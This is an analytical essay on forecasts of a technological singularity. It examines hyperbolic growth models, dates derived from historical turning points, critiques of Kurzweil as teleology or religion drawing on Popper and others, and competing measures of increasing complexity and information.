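Roodman applied the same mathematics to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In outline, his model is

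growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is output, s is a constant, B corresponds to b, and δ is usually a small steady loss. The shocks represent events such as epidemics, which could have delayed or sped up all later growth. Earlier authors had fitted a single smooth curve, but Roodman's model gives a distribution of possible histories, and so a probability for each date.

He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. The median year for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. With other versions of the data, the median is 2041 or 2060. Under the model, the probability that the explosion never comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this calculation assumes the form of the equation, so it can't show whether the equation will keep holding.

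The early data are also weak. Roodman sets income before 10,000 BCE at $400 a person and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. He puts the uncertainty in population at 75% either way in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. When he scaled the old figures up and down to test the effect of errors this large, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. Starting the data earlier changes the result much more. When he fits the model to a series that begins a million years ago and includes annual modern data, it gives humanity a 97.8% chance of never taking off from that starting point.

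A bigger difficulty is that recent growth has been too slow. Without the shocks, an explosion in 2047 with B at 0.55 requires output to be growing by about 6.5% a year already. Roodman notes that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. At that rate, the shortcut gives a date around 2070, and even that would require the growth rate to start rising again at once.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse after destroying a natural resource it depends on. His date is therefore not a confident forecast of either an explosion or a gentle turning point.

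Roodman takes acceleration seriously because of theory as well as the fit to historical data. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that some input, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If output helps to produce every input, steady growth is almost impossible, and either growth accelerates or the economy shrinks. Roodman therefore finds it puzzling that American income per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820.

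*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, offers an explanation for why growth has not increased since 1880. If new ideas become harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth steady. In the same models, growth accelerates again if more output leads to more people. Roodman considers the population explanation sensible but incomplete, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income growth held up. Neither account makes renewed acceleration inevitable, and in the colleague's it depends on whether extra output can once again increase the number of minds doing research.

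### Nordhaus looks for signs of an explosion

If the economy were nearing such a takeoff, signs should appear beforehand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out what they would be. He uses "singularity" for a boundary beyond which cheap computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, especially human labour. If they replace labour easily, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the fastest-improving part of the economy comes to dominate the rest. If they don't, the work that only people can do limits the growth of the whole economy.

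*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, describes one of his simulations. Labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital, is 1.25. When the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income grows as capital gets cheaper. Economic growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same.

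Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. As a singularity approaches:

- productivity growth should speed up;
- capital's share of income should climb towards 100%;
- capital goods should become cheap;
- the capital stock should grow relative to output;
- information technology should make up more of that stock;
- wages should rise faster and faster.

The data contradicted four of the six; productivity growth, for example, was slowing. Capital's share of income and the weight of information technology were moving in the right direction, but slowly. A forum post on the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, says he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

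His data predate the boom in generative AI, so they don't measure its effect on the economy. Slow growth in 2015 also wouldn't rule out a sudden change later. But economists can repeat these tests with new figures every year, long before any predicted date, so the tests are more useful for judging a forecast than another curve fitted to ancient output.

### Dates from turning points

Other authors have calculated dates from lists of historical turning points rather than from quantities that people can try to count, such as population and output. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, the American historian Henry Adams (1909) divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the "mechanical" phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The "electric" phase would last about 17.5 years and the "ethereal"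 phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the end would come around 2025.

The date that Adams's rule gives depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 30 decades, whose square root is about 5.5 decades, or 55 years. Working in decades moves his date from 1921 to 1978, and working in months moves it to 1905. Adams presented the calculation as an amateur's guess that physicists should improve on. He left open whether the end would bring a long stationary period or a transformation as complete as water turning to steam.

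The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a more careful attempt in the early 2000s, working in Big History, the study of history from the Big Bang onward. He listed twenty "phase transitions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, and found that each interval was on average 2.67 times shorter than the last. Intervals that shrink like this add up to a finite total, so the transitions converge on a date, which Korotayev reports was 2004. Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth.

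Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the same list and got 2027. He did the same with the milestones Kurzweil had taken from Modis and got 2029. In both cases the equation has the form

milestones per year = C/(t* − t)

C is about 1.9 for Panov's list and 2.05 for Modis's, and each curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev is impressed that two men working independently from different sources arrived at nearly the same curve. But the invented list that reproduced Kurzweil's straight line also gives this equation exactly, with C equal to 2, so the curves may agree because both men were looking back from the same present.

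The close fit also makes the date look firmer than it is. Moving the singularity from 2004 to 2029 hardly changes how well the curve fits an event a million years ago, so the date depends on a few recent milestones. Putting each of the last four gaps between milestones on Modis's list into Korotayev's equation gives dates of 2106, 2032, 2003 and 2042.

Korotayev reads the date as a turning point after which change slows down rather than explodes, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. His main evidence is the population record, where he places the turn at about 1973. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, another work of Big History, also predicts that the trend will bend as population growth did. The population record is good evidence that hyperbolic growth can end in a gradual slowdown, but it cannot show that technology will slow in the same way, because the fall in births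 had its own causes.

### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen applied the method to AI itself in a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He used five series: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; the amount of AI-processed text that a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems. To each he fitted the curve

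x = k/(t* − t) + c

He first looked for the single date that best fitted all five series, and the answer was always the latest date he let the computer try. A hyperbola that reaches infinity far enough in the future is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data best. He then looked for any series with a best date of its own. Only the paper count had one, a Tuesday in 2034, which he gave to the millisecond. When he left that series out, the best date was again the latest one in the search. Correcting three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had found did not change the date.

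Pedersen does not expect the number of papers to become infinite, so he treats the date as the point where the present trend must break, either because interest levels off or because something new begins. He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating.

The data do not support the first half of that conclusion. MMLU scores cannot rise above 100%, so they could not follow a hyperbola for long. Pedersen took the logarithm of the text-per-dollar figures before fitting them, so a straight line in that fit means exponential growth. The Copilot series has only two points, and a curve of this form can be made to pass through both.

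His test for a finite date is also flawed, because he compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. Any series that bends upwards will fit some hyperbola better than a line, even if it is growing exponentially and will never reach infinity. The paper count may therefore just be growing by a steady percentage each year.

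## Is the singularity a story about where history is heading?

Kurzweil calculates his dates from the price of computing, but he presents them as part of a much longer history. The first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* starts just after the Big Bang and ends with intelligence filling the universe. If his predictions depend on that history, anyone who doubts that the universe is heading anywhere should doubt the singularity too. Otherwise, readers can judge the predictions without it.

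### The six epochs

Kurzweil calls evolution "a process of creating patterns of increasing order". He divides it into six epochs, according to what carries the information.

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms form after the Big Bang and join into molecules, whose structure holds information.
2. Biology: molecules begin to copy themselves, and DNA keeps a record of what has worked.
3. Brains: animals store information in patterns of nerve cells, and humans learn to model the world in their heads.
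4. Technology: people build tools, and eventually machines that store and process information themselves.
5. The merger of technology and human intelligence: the singularity begins here.
6. The universe "wakes up": intelligence spreads from Earth and turns the matter and energy it reaches into computers.

Four of these epochs had begun when Kurzweil wrote, and two are predictions. He connects them through what he calls indirection, where each epoch supplies the means to create the next. DNA produced animals with brains, and human brains, with the help of thumbs, produced technology.

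Indirection runs from cause to effect, so it isn't teleology, which explains a process by its end. But it only explains how a later stage became possible. Plants and fungi have had DNA for as long as animals have but have no brains, and chimpanzees have no computers despite having brains and opposable thumbs. Kurzweil also notes that the laws of physics are exactly what they need to be for complexity to evolve. This too is a claim about what the universe allows, and many things it allows never happen.

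His language is more teleological than the mechanism he describes. In the prologue he calls the book "the story of the destiny of the human-machine civilization", and he calls the sixth epoch "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". He later writes that evolution moves "inexorably toward our conception of God" without ever reaching it. The philosopher Steinhart (2008) quotes this line in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*.

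Critics who read the singularity as a story of directed progress sometimes overstate their case. Fisher and Severini say Kurzweil describes the spread of order as the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change. On the page they cite, he writes only that he has "sought to understand the meaning and purpose" of the upheaval he has lived through. He also warns that the singularity will increase people's power to destroy, "so its full story has not yet been written". He seems to think that superhuman intelligence is certain to arrive but that its consequences are still partly open.

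### Teilhard de Chardin and the Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, told a similar story decades earlier. He finished *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s, but the Catholic Church forbade him to publish it, and it appeared only in 1955, after his death. Birx (2015), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, names four ideas central to Teilhard's thought: spirit that pervades everything, a law that consciousness rises with complexity, critical thresholds, and a future Omega Point. At the Omega Point, human minds converge in a final unity, which Teilhard identified with Christ.

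Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, lists six stages in Teilhard's book and says they mirror Kurzweil's epochs almost perfectly.

| Stage | Teilhard | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Earth forms | Physics and chemistry |
| 2 | Life | Biology |
| 3 | Brains | Brains |
| 4 | Humankind | Technology |
| 5 | The noosphere, a layer of shared thought around the Earth | Merger of technology and human intelligence |
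| 6 | Cosmic consciousness | The universe wakes up |

The match is looser than Wiley suggests. The second and third rows agree, but any history of how minds arose would also agree with them. In the fifth row, Wiley himself dates the start of the noosphere to the emergence of human consciousness, long ago, while Kurzweil's merger was still to come. The match in the last row is striking because no one could infer a conscious cosmos from the fossil record.

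Steinhart also finds six epochs in Teilhard, but he acknowledges sorting Teilhard's ideas under Kurzweil's headings. He also replaces "consciousness" with "computation" throughout, because he thinks atoms and polymers shouldn't be called conscious. This makes Teilhard's ideas easier to defend and more like Kurzweil's than they were. The theologian Ilia Delio, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, objects to the whole reading. In her view, Teilhard wanted to deepen biological life, not to escape its limits through technology.

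Teilhard also believed that Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself, which is teleology in the strict sense. In Kurzweil's account, nothing at the end of the process draws the universe towards it.

Whether Kurzweil took the idea from Teilhard is a separate question. Steinhart traces a route through the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who developed their own Omega Point theory in 1986, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew on it. Kurzweil discusses Moravec's books in his first chapter, so Moravec's influence on him is at least plausible. Wiley sees a sign of Teilhard's influence in the fact that Kurzweil never mentions him in some six hundred pages, although Teilhard was fashionable among technologists in the 1990s. But Kurzweil would also have left Teilhard out if he had never read him.

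Kurzweil's story also has too many possible sources for resemblance alone to identify one. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, goes back to Hegel, who described history as an ascent towards absolute knowledge, and to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose universe develops from chaos towards pure mind at an increasing speed. The similarities show that Kurzweil's story belongs to an old tradition, but not whether he borrowed it or worked it out himself.

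### Popper on trends and laws

The standard objection to stories of this kind comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief, which he found in Marx among others, that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course.

Popper's main argument depends on the difference between a law and a trend. A law describes what always happens under certain conditions, such as water at sea level boiling at 100°C, while a trend is a pattern in what happened in one place over one period. Life on Earth has evolved only once, so the course of its evolution is a trend, however regular it looks.

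Popper accepted that trends are real and that we can sometimes use them to make predictions, but we first have to find the conditions that sustain a trend and ask whether they will last. The historicist skips this step and treats the trend as unconditional. Popper's example was population growth. He wrote that a trend that had lasted for hundreds or even thousands of years might change within a decade. Von Foerster and his colleagues extended that same trend three years after Popper's book came out, and the growth rate peaked before the end of the 1960s.

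Popper also remarked that historicists scold others for failing to imagine change, yet cannot themselves imagine "a change in the conditions of change". This describes Kurzweil rather well. He complains that nearly everyone has an "intuitive linear view" of the future and expects progress to continue at today's pace, but he assumes that whatever has been speeding progress up will keep doing so.

In Kurzweil's defence, the law of accelerating returns is more than a bare trend, because he names two feedback loops behind it, better tools and growing investment. Those are conditions of the kind Popper asked for, and anyone can check whether they still hold. But the computing trend also depends on somebody finding a new method each time the old one runs out, and on chip factories remaining affordable and safe from war. Kurzweil discusses catastrophes in a later chapter, yet when he lists his principles,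 he says the law will continue until intelligence has come close to "saturating" the matter and energy in our part of the universe. He has no evidence that the conditions will last that long.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later. To predict a discovery in full is to make it now. Vinge had an answer of sorts in 1983. Fisher and Severini report that he held that the technical route to the singularity could not yet be predicted but was "not important".

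That answer is better than it sounds, because a forecaster might predict the pace of invention without knowing the inventions, just as an insurer can predict how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones. But the insurer has records of millions of similar lives, while Kurzweil has four changes of computing method and, for the passage from one epoch to the next, the history of a single planet. Popper's second argument therefore weakens a ten-year forecast of chip prices only slightly, but it greatly weakens the forecast of the later epochs.

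Popper also distinguished prophecy from technological prediction. A prophecy foretells an event that we cannot prevent, such as a typhoon. A technological prediction tells us how to get a result, such as how to build a shelter that will survive a typhoon. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity on the border between the two, because people regard it both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. Many texts combine the two, for example by making the technological prediction that a machine built a certain way could do research and the prophecy that history is taking us there.

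The economist Graeme Snooks applied this critique to the singularity in a 2020 chapter titled "Is Singularity a Scientific Concept, or the Metaphysical Construct of Historicism?" According to Fisher and Severini, he accuses Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism and argues that their models cannot support their conclusions. Yet Snooks still looks for a pattern in all of history. Harper (2020) reports in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book containing the chapter, that Snooks claims to have found history's true megatrend, which is exponential rather than hyperbolic. Popper would have asked Snooks, as he would have asked Kurzweil, under what conditions the trend continues.

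### Do Kurzweil's critics share his assumptions?

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that many of the people who expect powerful AI but reject Kurzweil's six epochs have kept his assumptions.

They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who don't. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable and weak ones think it likely. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, also make long-range predictions but expect slower growth. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a strong sceptic, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

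Fisher and Severini say that three questions divide the camps:

- Is intelligence without a biological body possible, and could we recognise it?
- How far ahead can we sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stagnate?

On the third question, they compare innovations with bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up progress elsewhere. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, a singularity results. If the two keep level, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks outpace innovations, growth stagnates. They conclude that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions, so the dispute is about philosophy and history.

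This goes too far, at least for the third question. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They would seem to have little reason to cite it if measurements had no bearing on the answer. Nobody can prove in advance which of the three worlds we live in, but that is true of every forecast.

Their most interesting claim is that some people who reject Kurzweil still believe history has a direction. They give three examples, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

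The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI. Bostrom rejects the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and instead concludes from surveys of experts that human-level machine intelligence will probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini reply that singularity enthusiasts probably shaped the survey results. Only 31% of those invited to the main survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the survey's organisers had run.

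The survey allows a partial check, because Vincent Müller and Bostrom published the results for each group. They asked for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, where one would expect the most enthusiasts, and 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. It was 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Leaving out the organisers' conferences therefore makes the date up to ten years later, but still mid-century.

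Only 29 of the hundred most-cited researchers answered the survey, and they may have absorbed the idea of a coming singularity from their surroundings. But Fisher and Severini have no evidence that they had. To find out, someone would have to ask experts for their reasons as well as their predicted dates. Bostrom had also made his conclusion conditional in an earlier paper, as Popper wanted forecasters to do. He wrote that a posthuman future requires present trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible.

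The second example is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later head of Microsoft AI. Fisher and Severini say that in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of company heads. They think he replaces Kurzweil's purposeful cosmos with an equally mysterious "technology". This criticism fits the passages that treat growth as a property of technology, but his other explanation is ordinary social science, and a change in costs or incentives would count against it. Suleyman also ends the book with ten steps for containing the technology, which would make little sense if he thought its whole course was fixed.

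The third is Sam Altman. Fisher and Severini quote his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* as promising a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Altman does say unconditionally that the coming changes are unstoppable, so the charge is fair on that point. But like Kurzweil, he treats only the arrival of these changes as certain, not a good outcome. He says the good future depends on planning, and most of the essay proposes taxing companies and land so that everyone shares in the wealth.

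Fisher and Severini make a good case against Altman's certainty and a partial case against Suleyman, but they only raise a suspicion about Bostrom. They are right that a writer can drop the word "singularity" and still present the outcome as inevitable. They also say that anyone who thinks human-level AI is near must assume that history will stay on its course and technology will keep growing exponentially. But a person could expect human-level AI soon because of what particular AI systems can already do, without any view about the last thousand years.

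### A direction from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, openly appeals to a cosmic direction. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who first posted under the name Beff Jezos, started the movement online in 2022 with several other pseudonymous writers. They want people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), they write that they aim to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.

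The e/acc writers build on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who calculated the minimum heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. He also proposed that matter exposed to a steady source of energy will, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. Living things are good at this. The e/acc writers extend the idea to economies and AI, and conclude that people should help the process along.

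England's proposal concerns what happens to driven matter under particular conditions, and physicists can test it in the laboratory. It doesn't address whether intelligence must appear. A forest fire releases in days the energy that trees took decades to store, and leaves behind something simpler than the forest. A universal tendency towards the fastest dissipation of energy would therefore give no reason to expect civilisations rather than fires. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't imply a direction towards intelligence either. Under this law, total entropy, roughly disorder, never falls in an isolated system. Order can still grow in one place if disorder increases enough elsewhere, but the law doesn't require it to.

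The moral step is no stronger, because even if physics did favour ever larger civilisations, it wouldn't follow that we should want them. The movement also has to explain why a process that physics favours needs supporters. Its members can answer that a bias towards growth doesn't guarantee it, and that governments could delay it for a long time. But we can't derive a date or a probability from a bias of unknown strength that governments can overcome.

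### The comparison with religion

Many critics go further and call the singularity a religion. The scholar Robert Geraci made the most detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found in Moravec and Kurzweil several features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: a world divided between good and bad, dissatisfaction with life in the present world, and the expectation of a new one in which people will have perfected bodies. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, calls his vision a "secular eschatology", meaning a doctrine of humanity's final destiny without God. Kurzweil has encouraged the religious comparison a little by answering "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

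In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess groups Kurzweil with Hegel and Teilhard as thinkers who see the universe developing towards a goal, as an acorn grows into an oak. Bess argues that nobody can confirm or refute such a vision, because we would have to stand outside history and see the whole of it. He adds that Kurzweil has no sense of tragedy. In October 1962, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that would have cut short the progress Kurzweil describes.

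Bess is right about the sixth epoch, which has no deadline, but not about everything Kurzweil predicts. Sarosiek objects to the tone of a headline in the 2024 book, which says that "diligent people" will reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030. The phrase means that medicine will add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The headline does sound like a proclamation, but it includes an event and a date, so people will be able to check it against mortality figures in the 2030s.

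Bess also tries to show that Kurzweil's arithmetic is absurd, but he makes a mistake. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of 2000, in the next fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval, to 3.5 years, 1.75 and so on, until after about 27 years a whole twentieth century of change fits into eight hours. Intervals that keep halving imply hyperbolic growth, but Kurzweil has the rate of progress doubling every decade, which is exponential growth. With that doubling, the same amount of change would still take nearly three years in the late 2020s. Kurzweil's rounded figures made this mistake easy to make, but a critic who has decided that a forecast is really a faith may also check its arithmetic less carefully.

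Even if the prediction resembled religion in every way, that would not make it false. Judging a claim by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a very small, dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later found the radiation left over from that early state, which supported the theory regardless of his religion.

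Kurzweil also gives a different account of where his ideas came from. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he says he began studying technology trends in the 1970s because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted to time his better. He says he turned to civilisation's place in the universe only after finishing a book in 1998. By then he had already predicted, in his first book, that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence before 2050. This is his own recollection, but the order of the books supports it.

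The philosopher Diane Proudfoot draws the comparison more usefully. In a 2012 essay, "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", she examines the promise that people will survive death as software. She argues that believers in uploading face the same kind of problem as believers in resurrection, who have long had to explain why the person who rises would be the one who died and not a replica. The objection would hold even if no religion had ever existed. It also doesn't affect the rest of the singularity idea, since machines could design better machines whether or not people can be uploaded.

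The resemblance does affect how much weight to give other people's confidence. Many will believe a prediction of immortality and abundance because they want it to be true, and their belief adds little to the evidence. Critics' confidence calls for the same caution. Danaylov (2026), in *NOT Logic, BIOLogic*, calls the singularity a religion in everything but name. He built a podcast on Kurzweil's ideas before turning against them, and he admits that he now profits from doubting Kurzweil as he once profited from quoting him. He compares belief in the singularity to the Marxism he was taught as a boy in communist Bulgaria, but he concedes that "two claims can share a shape without sharing a fate". He also accepts that the price curves are real, but he considers the claims that go beyond them theology.

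### Kurzweil's predictions without the epochs

To find out where that is, we can remove the six epochs and see which predictions still have support. The predictions below come from the list of principles in Kurzweil's first chapter.

| Prediction | Kurzweil's grounds | Without the epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar keeps doubling about every year | Price records; the feedback between tools and investment | Unchanged |
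| Effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s | Improving brain scans and models of brain regions | Unchanged |
| Computers pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s | The two predictions above | Unchanged |
| Machines redesign themselves, faster each time | Their speed and access to their own design; the long acceleration of evolution | Keeps the first reason, loses the second |
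| The rate of innovation keeps doubling every decade | Largely the list of milestones since the first cells | Loses most of its support |
| Intelligence fills the universe | The law of accelerating returns continues; the physics of computation | A speculation about what is physically possible |

The predictions with dates in the 2020s, whether or not they are accurate, do not depend on the epochs for those dates. Neither does the 2045 prediction, which Kurzweil based on computing power and a threshold he chose himself. The epochs mainly add confidence in the predictions. A reader who has followed the same process through atoms, cells and brains will find it natural for the process to continue through computers, and may not notice that each step needs its own evidence.

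This matters most in the fourth row. Kurzweil considers the objection that progress must stop accelerating once it becomes too fast for humans to follow. He answers that the shift to machine intelligence "will enable the trend to continue". His argument starts from the trend and uses self-improving machines to explain how it continues. Without the epochs, someone must show that machines can improve themselves, and that each improvement makes the next one easier, before concluding that progress will accelerate.

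## Does complexity or information increase over time?

In his account of six epochs, Kurzweil assumes that order has been increasing since the Big Bang. We can check that claim independently of the singularity. Most biologists accept that the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. They disagree about how to measure complexity and about whether anything pushes it upwards.

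### Five measures and three substances

Writers who say that order, information or complexity increases may mean any of five quantities.

- Thermodynamic entropy, the quantity in the second law, is k ln W. W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, and k is a constant.
- Shannon information measures how unpredictable a message is. If each symbol i has probability pᵢ, the average is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per symbol. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, and a coin with two heads gives none.
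- Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pattern. The digits of π look random, but a short program generates them, so *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* uses π as an example of a pattern that only appears complex.
- Functional information measures how rare it is for an arrangement to do a particular job. If a fraction F of all possible arrangements do the job well enough, the functional information is −log₂ F bits. One arrangement in 1,024 gives 10 bits.
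- Energy rate density is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass.

The table applies these measures to equal masses of helium, diamond and bacterial DNA, each sealed in a container at room temperature.

| Measure | Helium | Diamond | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic entropy | Highest | Lowest | Between |
| Shannon information in the atoms' positions | Highest | Lowest | Between |
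| Algorithmic complexity of those positions | Highest | Lowest | Between |
| Functional information for building a bacterium | Undefined | Undefined | High |
| Functional information for scratching glass | Undefined | High | Undefined |
| Energy rate density | Zero | Zero | Zero |

Helium comes first on three measures because nobody can predict where its atoms are or describe their positions briefly. If "information" means any of those three, a universe that broke down into gas would gain information. Shuffling the letters of the DNA at random would hardly change the first three rows, but the DNA could no longer build a bacterium. Functional information captures that difference, but it depends on the job, and no arrangement of helium atoms can do either job in the table. Anyone who claims that information increases therefore has to specify which kind and, for functional information, which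 job.

### Energy flow from stars to societies

In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) rejects information as a measure of complexity because scientists can't agree how to define or measure it. Counting genes or DNA letters doesn't solve the problem. A lungfish's genome has about 133 billion letters to a human's 3.2 billion, and an apple has about 57,000 genes to a human's 22,300. Chaisson prefers energy rate density because stars, plants and cities all need a flow of energy to keep going, and we can measure it in the same units for each.

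The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A galaxy gives off even less per kilogram, because much of its matter doesn't shine. Living things typically use around one watt per kilogram, and the human brain uses about 14. *An Economy Viewed as a Far-from-Equilibrium System* reports Chaisson's figures for societies as 4 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers and 200 for a modern society, which is a million times the Sun's figure.

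Energy use per kilogram clearly separates stars from living things, but it separates simple organisms from advanced ones less well. Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020) reanalysed Chaisson's estimates in *Life's Energy and Information* and found no support for the idea that more advanced organisms use more energy per kilogram. Most forms of life fall within the same range. A mouse uses several times as much per kilogram as a person because small animals lose heat faster.

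The figure for modern society also depends on what counts as its mass. At 200 watts per kilogram, a 60 kg person would account for 12 kilowatts, which only makes sense if the energy includes cars, factories and power stations but the mass includes only people. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute estimated in 2020 that everything people have made, including roads and buildings, weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing the world's energy use, about 20 trillion watts, by that mass gives roughly 0.02 watts per kilogram, a fiftieth of the figure for a typical living thing.

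*Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* points out that efficiency is also a problem for energy rate density as a measure of complexity. A graphics card that draws 575 watts and weighs two kilograms has about twenty times the brain's energy rate density. A more efficient card that did the same work would count as less complex by that measure. Energy flow may be necessary for complexity, but more of it doesn't always mean more complexity.

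Chaisson doesn't think the universe is heading toward us or our machines. He calls the path that led to humans aimless and meandering, and writes that the arrow in his diagram of cosmic history "points at nothing particular in space, and certainly not humanity".

### A law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), the astrobiologist Michael Wong, the philosopher Carol Cleland, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a new law of nature, that functional information increases in any system where selection acts on many different configurations. They define selection more broadly than Darwin did, so a mineral that resists decay while others break down has been selected for stability. They note that the oldest minerals in the cosmos were of about 20 kinds, while Earth now has more than 5,900, and that stars turned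 a few light elements into the whole periodic table.

A strand of RNA ten letters long, which has 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible sequences, illustrates the law. Suppose 1,024 of those sequences speed up some chemical reaction tenfold or more, and only one speeds it up a hundredfold. Meeting the tenfold standard then requires 10 bits of functional information, and meeting the hundredfold standard requires 20. If selection replaces a sequence that barely meets the tenfold standard with the best one, functional information rises by 10 bits.

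Functional information rises by definition when the standard rises, because fewer sequences meet a higher standard. The law proposed by Wong and colleagues could be false only in its claim that selection will keep finding better arrangements. They give two reasons to expect this. New components, such as the heavy elements made in exploding stars, increase the number of possible arrangements, and competition raises the standard, as in the long contest between viruses and cells. They also expect interruptions, such as when a planet freezes and mineral evolution almost stops.

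The law is hard to test on real systems because calculating functional information requires knowing how well every possible arrangement would do the job, which Wong and colleagues concede is not feasible for most complex systems. Functional information also depends on the environment. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) describes how the functional information of an enzyme that HIV needs falls when patients take antiviral drugs and rises again as the virus becomes resistant.

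Parasites are a harder case, because many of them have lost organs and genes that their ancestors had. Wong and colleagues answer that an organism can lose some functions while gaining functional information for the function under selection. That is possible, but it makes the law very difficult to refute unless someone names the function beforehand. *Law of Genome Evolution Direction* (2008), which proposed an earlier law of growing genetic information, excluded parasitic bacteria as cases of "retrogression", but leaving out decreases biases the result toward an increase.

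Wong and colleagues suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan, which has a rich organic chemistry and no known life. They think selection might favour graphene, a sheet of carbon that can store hydrogen, because the hydrogen could help to replenish the methane on which Titan's chemistry depends. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for graphene. Finding it wouldn't be enough to show selection, because it might form there for ordinary chemical reasons. The mission would also have to find signs that the graphene helps to sustain the methane.

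The ecologist Meredith Root-Bernstein replied with a letter titled *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity* (2024). In *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024), Wong, Bartlett and colleagues deny that they assume any agent or goal. They compare information to mass, which helps us describe gravity without being an agent that causes it. They accept that most of the universe remains simple and that the complexity of atoms and minerals may level off, but they write that life is perhaps the only known system whose evolution is truly open-ended.

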